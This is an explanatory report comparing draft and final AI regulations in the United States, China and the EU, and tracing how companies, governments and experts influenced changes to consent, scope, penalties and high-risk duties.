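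Its firmest safety requirement applied instead to institutions that receive federal research money. They would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, a precaution against someone using AI to help make a biological weapon.

Anthropic said after the plan's release that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but this overlap does not show that the submission influenced them. The government received more than 10,000 comments and the plan made over 90 recommendations, so many respondents could find something in it that resembled their own proposals. The White House did not publish an earlier draft or explain which comments had changed the text. Anthropic had also asked for restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license those sales again.

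### The EU's AI Continent Action Plan

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. Most of it concerned investment, including up to five "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The plan did not change any duty in the AI Act, but the Commission promised a help desk for companies trying to comply with it. The Commission also opened a consultation in which businesses could report where uncertainty about the Act was holding back their use of AI.

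Unlike in the United States, much of the EU consultation accompanied the plan and was meant to inform later measures, so a company's response could affect those measures more than the plan. Seven months later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules. The delay was broadly consistent with business complaints about uncertainty that spring, but those complaints were too general to explain the specific dates the Commission chose.

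## Draft and final AI rules in China

Chinese companies make most of their requests in private, but the CAC usually publishes an AI rule twice, first as a draft for comment and then in final form. Comparing the two texts shows which duties became lighter or heavier, but not who asked for the change. To find that out, a researcher has to trace the wording back to the people who argued over it.

### Tracing a rule back to its sources

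Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this work "reverse engineering". In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), he starts with a finished regulation and breaks it into its terms, concepts and requirements. He then looks for each one in earlier state newspapers, academic papers, company reports and rules. He also talks to people who advised the drafters.

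His model of Chinese policymaking has four layers:

- **Real-world roots:** a new technology, a scandal or an economic problem creates a need for a rule.
- **Xi Jinping and Party ideology:** these set the general direction and rule out some responses. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had taken a hand in the detail of AI rules.
- **The "world of ideas":** scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue about the problem and propose solutions.
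- **The bureaucracy:** the CAC and other agencies write the text and bargain over it.

Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Companies do most of their lobbying in the third, but they can also influence the fourth, because the CAC knows more about controlling online content than about how AI works. It may consult more than a hundred outside experts on one regulation, including some from industry, and may ask some advisers to draft passages. The draft then circulates among the CAC's bureaus and other ministries before the public sees it, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024).

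The method most clearly shows influence by journalists. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed couriers to run red lights and ride against traffic. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, drafted the following year, required companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and the public anger it caused were the reason for this requirement. Their account meets the third level of proof, and the delivery companies had no reason to want the requirement.

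Sheehan's method works less well for private lobbying, which usually leaves nothing to trace.

### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

Sheehan's main example of company influence is a change of name. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama. The video went viral, and officials soon began to treat deepfakes as a problem to regulate. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large video and games businesses, had a lot to gain from AI-generated media and reason to fear broad restrictions on it.

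In a May 2020 report, Tencent's in-house research institute called the term "deepfake" "amateur and unscientific" and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, but urged governments not to rush into regulation. Sheehan found that "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee still called for rules on "deepfakes". The draft that the CAC published in January 2022 had "deep synthesis" in its title, and the word "deepfake" appeared nowhere in the regulation.

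The case reaches the second level of proof because Tencent's proposal is on record and the rule then matched it. Sheehan doesn't claim that it reaches the third. He writes that Tencent's staff may have pressed officials to use the term, or that officials may have picked it up once it had spread. Regulators could also have preferred the term on technical grounds, because it was more accurate for a rule that covers AI-written text as well as swapped faces.

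It is less clear that Tencent benefited. The new name did not remove any duty, and the definition that came with it was wider. Tencent's report had tried to show how useful the technology could be by describing many kinds of generated media besides face swaps. The CAC's rule also covered text, audio, images and virtual scenes. Sheehan thinks the report may have contributed to this wider scope, although regulators may have planned it already. If the report did contribute, then in the best-documented case of a company influencing a Chinese AI rule, the company helped make the rule stricter in one respect, by widening whom it covers.

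### The generative AI measures of 2023

The deep synthesis rule became final five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC decided it needed another rule for chatbots and published a draft on 11 April 2023. The final version appeared in July, and Sheehan added a note to his paper calling the final rule "significantly less restrictive".

| Subject | April draft | July final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
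| Research and non-public use | The draft applied to developing and using products that serve the public, with no exemption for research | Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt | Narrower coverage |
| Training data | Providers must ensure its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities | A duty to try replaces a duty to succeed |
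| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable | A duty to try replaces a duty to succeed |
| Prohibited output | Within three months, providers must retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a repeat | Providers must promptly stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities | No three-month limit; a new duty to report |
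| Assessment before launch | All public services | Only services able to sway public opinion | Narrower coverage |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None, but regulators can suspend the service | Weaker penalty |
| Core socialist values | Required | Required | None |

The changes to the accuracy duties may have done the public little harm, even though they look the most dramatic. Developers train language models on text from millions of websites and cannot check that it is all true. The models also sometimes invent facts, and no developer knew how to prevent this completely. Sheehan called the draft's standard for training data "potentially impossible" to meet. Such a duty would not have made chatbots reliable, but a regulator could have used it to punish any company it chose.

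The new wording on prohibited output is harder to classify. Companies no longer had a fixed deadline for retraining their models, which can be slow and expensive, but they had to report illegal content to the authorities, which the April draft had not required. Much of this content is illegal for political reasons, so the reporting duty serves censorship as well as user protection.

The research exemption matters more for frontier-model safety. A developer can train a very capable model and let its employees use it without any duty under these measures until it offers the model to the public. Before then, someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm inside the company. The April draft also mainly covered public services, so the exemption may only have confirmed an existing gap.

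Dropping the fines changed little, because the maximum of 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) was trivial for Alibaba or Baidu, and heavier penalties in China's data laws still applied. The power to suspend a service was always the greater threat. Regulators also kept more control than the final text provides for. In 2023 they began refusing to accept a company's registration until they were satisfied with its model, a practice Sheehan compares to a licensing system. They could therefore still informally require some of what the CAC had removed from the draft.

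### Why the 2023 draft became weaker

Companies lobbied on the draft after it was published, according to Sheehan, who also lists public workshops and academic writing as part of the debate. But there is no public comment file, so for most of the changes in the table, the evidence of company influence does not fully reach the first level.

The economic explanation is better supported. On 28 April 2023, seventeen days after the draft, the Party's Politburo called for more attention to developing artificial general intelligence, while also mentioning its risks. Urban youth unemployment was above 20 percent. Both facts fit Angela Zhang's reading of the final measures as a pro-growth signal.

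Ministries may also have changed the text as they bargained over it. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final version. They included the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry, which all have the job of promoting Chinese technology. Sheehan calls China's ministries "fractious" and gives an example of one apparently adding its own clause to the rules on recommendation algorithms. The competition regulator joined as a co-signatory after the draft, and the final rules contained a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition.

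These explanations can all be true at once. A company that feared the training-data rule could have complained to the industry ministry, which could have used the weak economy as an argument against the CAC. Economic worries explain why the government wanted a lighter rule in the summer of 2023 better than they explain why the CAC rewrote the accuracy duties in particular. Someone had to explain that language models could not meet those duties. Companies knew this from experience, but so did many Chinese academics, who were saying similar things in public. The 2023 changes therefore look more like a growth policy informed by technical advice than like regulatory capture, though the public record does not rule out a larger role for companies.

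### A prediction about companion chatbots

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published its next major draft, a set of measures on human-like AI services, which cover chatbots that imitate a person and interact with users emotionally. The public could comment until 25 January 2026, and outsiders had a chance to predict the changes before the final measures came out on 10 April. The measures took effect on 15 July.

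The Chinese government was worried about emotional dependence on AI companions and about suicide. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, point to the influence of American cases, especially a lawsuit over a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.ai chatbot. They write that China had not yet had an incident with comparable publicity. But Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, cite state media reports from June 2025 that a chat app called Zhumengdao had led a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

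Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, wrote that AI companies would collectively object to the draft and that the final version would differ significantly from it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translated the article for his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, he wrote that companies would likely target the rule on consent to training. He also predicted that the CAC would water down the requirement for training data to reflect "core socialist values", because it would be so hard to enforce. Singer and Sheehan called the consent rule "a prime candidate for being softened or removed entirely".

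### Consent to training on conversations

An existing standard let Chinese chatbot companies train their models on users' conversations by default, as long as users could reach the opt-out setting in no more than four clicks. Article 15 of the draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training on any of their conversations.

Chen showed his readers the opt-out screen in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and asked whether they would agree if the same request appeared as soon as they opened the app. Most people would probably refuse or ignore it, and ByteDance would lose data it uses to improve its models.

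The prediction about consent was correct. In City-Yuwa's 2026 translation of the final measures, Article 16 requires separate consent only for conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. Companies can still train on other conversations by default. China's 2021 personal information law already required separate consent for handling sensitive information, such as details of a person's health, finances or religion, so the CAC removed most of what the draft would have added.

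The remaining rule could still be awkward for companion apps, whose users often talk about their health and private lives. A company has to separate those passages from the rest or ask for consent to use everything. The change is much more useful for a general chatbot that mostly answers questions.

### Core socialist values

Ding's prediction about political values was mostly wrong. The draft told companies to use datasets that conformed to core socialist values and reflected "fine traditional Chinese culture". The final Article 11 drops the reference to traditional culture but still requires training data to meet the requirements of core socialist values. Ding had cited Article 6 of the draft, but that article encouraged companies to build an "application ecosystem" in line with those values and imposed no duty on training data. The final rules did drop that phrase.

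Other political controls became more detailed. The draft already prohibited content that endangered national security, damaged the nation's honour or promoted illegal religious activity. The final text adds inciting the overthrow of the socialist system, promoting "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own) and violating core socialist values. Existing internet rules contain similar lists, so the additions may not have changed much for companies, but they show that the CAC did not relax its controls on political content when it made concessions on consent.

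### What happened to the protections for users

The changes to user protection went in both directions, as a comparison of the draft with the final text shows.

| Protection | December draft | April final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned | Added |
| Consent for minors to use other companions | A guardian's consent up to age 18 | A guardian's consent up to age 14 | Cut for ages 14 to 17 |
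| Minor mode, age checks and parental controls | Required | Required | Kept |
| Minors' conversation data | Guardians must agree separately to sharing it with third parties and can have it deleted | No such powers for guardians; they must agree to the processing of data about under-14s | Mostly cut |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | Allowed, with guidance and risk warnings | Cut |
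| A user who threatens suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Human takeover cut |
| Emergency contacts at registration | For minors and older users | For users in general | Extended |
| Encouraging dependence | Not allowed as a design goal | Not allowed as a goal; also a ban on pandering to users in ways that cause dependence | Added |
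| Serious safety problems | The company restricts the service, keeps records and reports to the authorities | The company restricts the service and keeps records | Reporting cut |

The rules for minors are the clearest example of how the final measures became stricter but covered less. The draft would have allowed a sixteen-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with a parent's consent. The final measures bar companies from offering one to minors, even with that consent. But a sixteen-year-old can now use other emotional companions without asking a parent, unless the service counts as another kind of "intimate relationship", a term the measures give examples of but do not define.

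Older people lost more protection in the final rules. The draft would have barred companies from selling them chatbots that imitate their relatives. The final Article 15 only requires companies to guide older users, display clear warnings and respond to requests for help. Dong and Wang criticise the measures for using age to decide who is vulnerable. Adults with a serious mental illness get only the general protections, although doctors would consider them at particular risk.

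Removing the human takeover requirement was probably a smaller loss than it seems. A company with millions of users would have needed trained staff available at all hours. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law whom Singer and Sheehan cite, warned that a stranger appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. Specialists with no stake in the companies had therefore also criticized the clause, as the expertise account would predict. The final duty to intervene is also slightly wider than the draft's. It applies when a conversation clearly shows a threat to someone's life or a major financial loss, whereas the draft required a human takeover only when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm.

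There is no similar defence for dropping the duty to report serious safety problems. Reporting costs a company little compared with round-the-clock crisis staff, and it lets the regulator learn of dangers that other services may share. Companies still submit safety assessments when they launch a service, change it significantly or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These assessments must cover how the company deals with users in crisis, but they are a poor substitute for reporting accidents promptly.

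### Whom the measures cover and what they cost

The CAC also narrowed the measures' scope. The draft covered products that simulate human personality and engage in "emotional interaction". Singer and Sheehan pointed out that this could describe nearly every public chatbot, since most will respond emotionally if a user wants them to. They doubted that the CAC meant to burden the whole industry. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a test based on whether a system detects emotions, adjusts its answers to them and responds in a consistently empathetic style.

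The final measures do not use Hong's test, but they apply only to *sustained* emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research among the exclusions. These exclusions help frontier developers, whose chatbots mostly do that kind of work. But the exclusions are conditional, so a work assistant that also offers continuing emotional companionship can still fall under the measures.

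The CAC also deleted the draft's definition of a "provider". Dong and Wang note that this makes it unclear whether the measures bind only the company that runs a companion app or also the developer that supplies the underlying model. Alibaba might argue that it is responsible for its own chatbot but not for a virtual boyfriend that a small company built on an Alibaba model.

The final measures set heavier penalties than the draft, which had no fines of its own. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. The lower range is the one the CAC removed from its generative AI rule three years earlier. These fines are tiny for a large developer, but companies probably didn't ask for them.

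The weaker final text still had practical effects. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots when the measures took effect in July. Just Security described users mourning chatbots that they had modelled on dead relatives and partners, even though the measures do not prohibit such chatbots for adults. Removing personas may have been cheaper than complying for companies whose chatbots are mainly work tools, but a small firm that sells only companion chatbots does not have that option.

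### What companies gained in 2026

The final measures are not clearly weaker or stronger than the draft on safety. They cover fewer services and drop some important duties, especially reporting, but they ban virtual partners for minors and add fines. Much as in the draft, companies assess themselves and provincial regulators review their reports. The political controls remain and are more detailed.

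The changes that helped companies most, on consent and scope, affected data and products that matter to China's position in AI. The state-direction account predicts this, as well as the lack of change on political values. A simple capture account does not easily explain the new ban and the fines, though companies may have cared much less about those than about their training data.

No AI developer's comment on the draft is public. Chen works for a securities firm, and his article predicted AI companies' objections but did not report a request from any of them. Even his correct prediction about consent therefore does not meet the first level of proof, though it shows that people who understood the companies' interests could identify in advance a clause that would change.

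The other ministries' involvement may also explain the changes, and the two texts contain some evidence for this. As in 2023, the CAC issued the draft alone, and the NDRC and the industry ministry joined it for the final version, this time with the police ministry and the market regulator. Dong and Wang note that the final Article 3 newly commits to giving development and security equal weight. The CAC had added the same principle to the final generative AI measures in 2023, when the NDRC and the industry ministry had also just joined.

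## Draft and final text of the EU AI Act

A researcher who studies a Chinese AI rule usually has two texts to compare. For the EU's AI Act, there are at least four: the European Commission's proposal, the negotiating positions of the Council and the Parliament, and the law itself. EU institutions must also release many internal documents on request, and some companies' private papers have become public this way. The final bargaining is much less open, because negotiators from the three institutions meet in private sessions called trilogues.

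### OpenAI's paper of 2022

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, so software that sorts job applications was high-risk and a spam filter was not. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which developers train without a particular use in mind. In 2022, legislators considered drafts that would have treated general-purpose systems as high-risk.

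Three OpenAI employees raised this with Commission officials in June 2022. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper, which TIME published the following year with Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI asked them to:

- stop treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default;
- drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work;
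- exempt minor tasks in employment and education, such as drafting a job description;
- let companies update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess it.

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 did not label general-purpose systems high-risk, and it left out the amendment on human-like output. Legislators also added an exemption, now Article 6(3) of the Act, for systems that have no material effect on a human decision. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that this "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The request about updates became mostly unnecessary, because the final Act requires no official assessment before a company releases a general-purpose model.

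These changes reach the second level of proof, but there is little evidence that OpenAI caused them. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky use. Council officials had received OpenAI's paper, but in December 2022 the Council proposed applying some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems anyway. Parliament dropped the idea, and OpenAI had addressed its paper to the Commission and the Council.

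OpenAI's argument had some merit, since the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. But a small company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot easily fix the model's faults or find out how the developer trained it.

Parliament created a separate category for "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category, which let it avoid the high-risk label but not regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the threat.

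### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

In autumn 2023, Spain chaired the Council and proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. The negotiators made progress until November, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. Euractiv (2023) reported that the three countries wanted a code of conduct with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports their argument that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology. IBM had made the same argument to the US Senate that May.

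France, Germany and Italy called their plan for regulating AI "mandatory self-regulation", but the rules would have bound only companies that signed up to them, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

Parliament refused, and Axel Voss, a German member, wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency and cybersecurity, which the Act already covered. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept some duties for the most powerful models. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023), Meyer called the compromise "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's text and expected the talks to run into 2024. Negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session.

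| Aspect | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | All foundation models | Companies of any size that sign a code | All general-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations |
| What it obliges | Assess risks, prevent illegal output, disclose use of copyrighted material | Follow the code | Documentation and copyright duties for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security above the threshold |
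| Who checks | Public authorities | Possibly a European authority later | The AI Office |
| What the penalty is | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

The governments' main request failed, because the Act binds every developer of a general-purpose model and lets the AI Office fine those that break the rules. The governments did better on models below the computing threshold. Parliament had wanted all foundation models to undergo risk assessment, but the final Act requires mostly documentation for the smaller ones. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time. Frontier developers have since trained many models above it, so the heavier duties now matter much more.

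The final Act is weaker than Parliament's text for most models but much stricter than the 2021 proposal, which set no duties for any model. Under the capture account, rules should loosen between the first draft and the final text. The Act's rules tightened, largely because legislators had seen from ChatGPT what the first draft left out.

### Small European firms and large American ones

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales" in the final months. Both had unusually good access for their size. Mistral had 22 employees and was about two months old when its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also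 met the whole cabinet at a government retreat in August.

The German case is better documented. LobbyControl, a German watchdog, obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha asked for rules on the uses of AI models, not on the models themselves. The German government then took that position, so its policy reaches the second level of proof.

Much of the evidence from France concerns Cédric O, Mistral's adviser and a former digital minister. He called for more regulation in 2022, while still in office, but in 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would threaten Europe's competitiveness. Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, attended a dinner with President Macron that Mistral also attended. He wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. His account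 is close to the third level of proof for French policy, but he did not say that the announcement concerned the AI Act.

The start-ups were pleased with the final Act. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "a lot of work" for late improvements.

The American companies had more money and met more officials. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day. In 2023, 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), published before the final deal, describes the American companies as central to the push against rules for foundation models, with support from large member states.

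Nine months earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) had already credited American companies with weakening the Act. It also describes late pressure from the US government. The American companies may have mattered more early on and the start-ups more at the end. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had argued against the high-risk label before Mistral existed. By November 2023, however, the decision depended on national governments, and a French or German minister would sooner take a political risk for a domestic company than for Google.

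Several facts suggest that the start-ups do not deserve all the credit, even for what happened in November. Italy signed the paper although neither company was Italian, and larger European companies were lobbying for the same outcome. German officials also had their own motives. An internal memo from April 2023 advised the economy ministry to make itself "visible" on AI because of the press coverage. A government that wanted a national AI champion might have opposed the rules even without the 12 meetings.

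The computing threshold helped the start-ups because it put the heaviest duties on their American rivals. But Spain had proposed stricter duties for more powerful models before the three governments wrote their paper, so the Act's tiers did not originate with that paper. The three governments also asked for self-regulation for companies of every size, which would have freed OpenAI as well as Mistral from those duties.

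The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks had noticed less American lobbying towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work". In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The investment does not show that Mistral was a front, because Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules and Microsoft could benefit from that opposition without paying for it.

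There is therefore good evidence that the start-ups influenced Germany's negotiating position, and weaker evidence that they influenced France's. The evidence does not show that they had more influence on the Act itself than the American companies, which had secured their main request before the start-ups' campaign began.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed and cut

The European Commission proposed to amend the Act little more than a year after it came into force. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, was the AI part of a wider "Digital Omnibus" that would also loosen data protection law. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

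| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting those duties, although under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day.

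The European Union's final text also reduces what companies must do in several smaller ways:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI properly. They only have to take measures to support it.
- The AI Act no longer applies directly to most AI in machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
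- AI that a manufacturer uses solely for convenience or better performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.
- More small and medium-sized companies can use simplified documents.
- Companies that already had a generative AI system on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add hidden markers to its output.

The machinery change may do the public little harm if the Commission writes the replacement rules well and on time. Weakening the AI literacy duty is more clearly a loss, but probably a small one, because the old wording didn't define how much knowledge was enough.

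### Who asked for the delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, had called for a pause in June. The Commission publicly ruled one out in July, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. France and Germany called for a one-year delay the day before the proposal came out, too late to have prompted it, although they may have asked privately before then.

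The trade bodies' requests are easier to compare with the text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with papers that companies and associations had submitted, many of them in a public consultation. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) summarises the result: seven of eight changes closely matched the industry's requests. However, only three of the eight concerned the AI Act, and the comparison covers only the proposal. The result is different when the final law is included.

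| Request | Who made it | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards are ready | DigitalEurope; CCIA asked for a similar delay to the whole Act | Start date depends on when standards and other support are ready, with a final deadline | Fixed dates, whether or not standards are ready |
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | No | No |
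| End registration of systems that companies exempt under Article 6(3) | Dot Europe; DigitalEurope wanted no registration at all | Yes | No; companies still register, with less information |
| Allow the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems and models | Google and the trade body ITI | Yes, where "necessary" | Yes, where "strictly necessary" |

DigitalEurope, CCIA and Dot Europe are trade associations whose members include large American technology companies.

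The registration request concerns the exemption that OpenAI welcomed in 2023. Under Article 6(3), a company that works in a high-risk field can decide that its system poses no significant risk, but it must then register the system in a public database, where journalists and regulators can find it. The Commission included the request in its proposal, which would have removed the registration requirement. Leufer called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in the final law.

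Google got the wider permission to use sensitive data that it wanted, but with conditions. Companies must first show that other data would not work, and they must protect the sensitive data from outsiders and delete it after correcting the bias in their systems. This permission could also reduce discrimination, because without data on ethnicity a company cannot easily tell whether its system treats ethnic groups differently.

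Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also say the Trump administration helped the campaign for delay. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions one documented American request, a letter in which the US Mission to the EU objected to the code for general-purpose models rather than asking for a delay.

### How the Commission justified the delay

The Commission said that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that many national authorities were not ready. Legislators repeated both reasons in the preamble to the final law, where they also maintained that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That claim is hard to accept for the period before December 2027, when job and loan applicants will lack protections they would otherwise have had.

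The reasons for the delay are sound, because without standards a small manufacturer would have had to guess what "appropriate" testing meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. Companies had made the same point, so the delay reaches the second level of proof. But the Commission could have postponed the rules because the standards were late, even if no company had written to it. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had also promised in late 2024 to reduce the burden on business, which fits the state-direction account.

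The cause of the change to the AI literacy duty is better documented. The preamble cites "experience shared by stakeholders" as a reason for making the duty lighter, which shows that outside views contributed to the change. It does not identify the stakeholders, so it does not show that a frontier developer's request contributed.

### What legislators added, and what they left for frontier models

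PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament agreed its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Parliament replaced the Commission's flexible start date with fixed dates and added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The final law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026 and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

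The bans cover both apps built to make such images and general image generators that users can predictably get them from, if the company offering the generator has no reasonable safeguards. This is a new safety requirement for frontier developers, but those that already block these images effectively have little to change.

Legislators also strengthened the AI Office. If Google builds a recruitment tool on its own Gemini model, the AI Office now supervises the tool instead of national authorities. The Office can demand access to the system, inspect and seal company offices, and impose fines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Google may prefer one regulator to 27, so it could welcome this change even though it strengthens enforcement.

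For frontier models, the Omnibus did not change the computing threshold or the duties on testing, incident reporting and security. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, despite Meta's request and the European companies' letter. The main change was procedural. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice for these models formal legal approval across the EU, but developers can still rely on a code that it finds adequate.

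The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, narrowed them somewhat and lightened a few obligations. It also strengthened the body that checks compliance and added two bans with heavy penalties. The industry got most of the delays it wanted, but requests to delay the rules on frontier models failed.

### Reactions from industry and rights groups

Many businesses thought the EU had done too little. Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026) reports on Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, which found the simplification drive slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the lobby group BusinessEurope said efforts to cut burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks. These complaints covered about a dozen packages, on subjects from chemicals to defence, so they are weak evidence of what businesses thought of the AI rules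 in particular.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo addresses those rules in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

Rights groups thought the EU had gone too far. In April 2026, Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* described the plans as an attack, backed by powerful corporations, on protections against states and companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warned that a delay would leave risky systems on the market and give lobbyists time to ask for more cuts. Legislators later restored registration but kept the delay in the final text.

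Some members of the Parliament seem to have had doubts too. The final text passed in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Only 23 members had abstained in March.

Raposo and the two campaign groups disagree about what should happen to the high-risk rules, but both sides give reasons to expect another dispute over them before December 2027. The duties remain in the law almost unchanged, so companies that consider them too heavy still have a reason to lobby, and they now have sixteen more months to do so.

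## Drafts of the EU code of practice

The Omnibus left in place the AI Act's duties on testing, incident reporting and security for developers of frontier models, but the Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. Between September 2024 and July 2025, thirteen outside experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to fill in the detail. They published three drafts before the final text, with notes explaining many of the changes. In several notes, the experts say they changed a clause because developers objected to it, a kind of evidence that is missing for most AI rules.

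### What signing the code does

A developer that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way. The Commission and the board of member states have accepted the code as adequate for showing compliance. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe it as a way to help developers comply while other bodies write technical standards.

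The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is optional, which gave large developers a bargaining advantage they lack with an ordinary law. The code would have been of little use to the AI Office if OpenAI and Google had refused to sign it, so the drafters had a reason to keep the text acceptable to the companies whose behaviour it was meant to change.

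### Who had access to the drafters

The AI Office chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interest in the outcome. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 participants could comment. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336.

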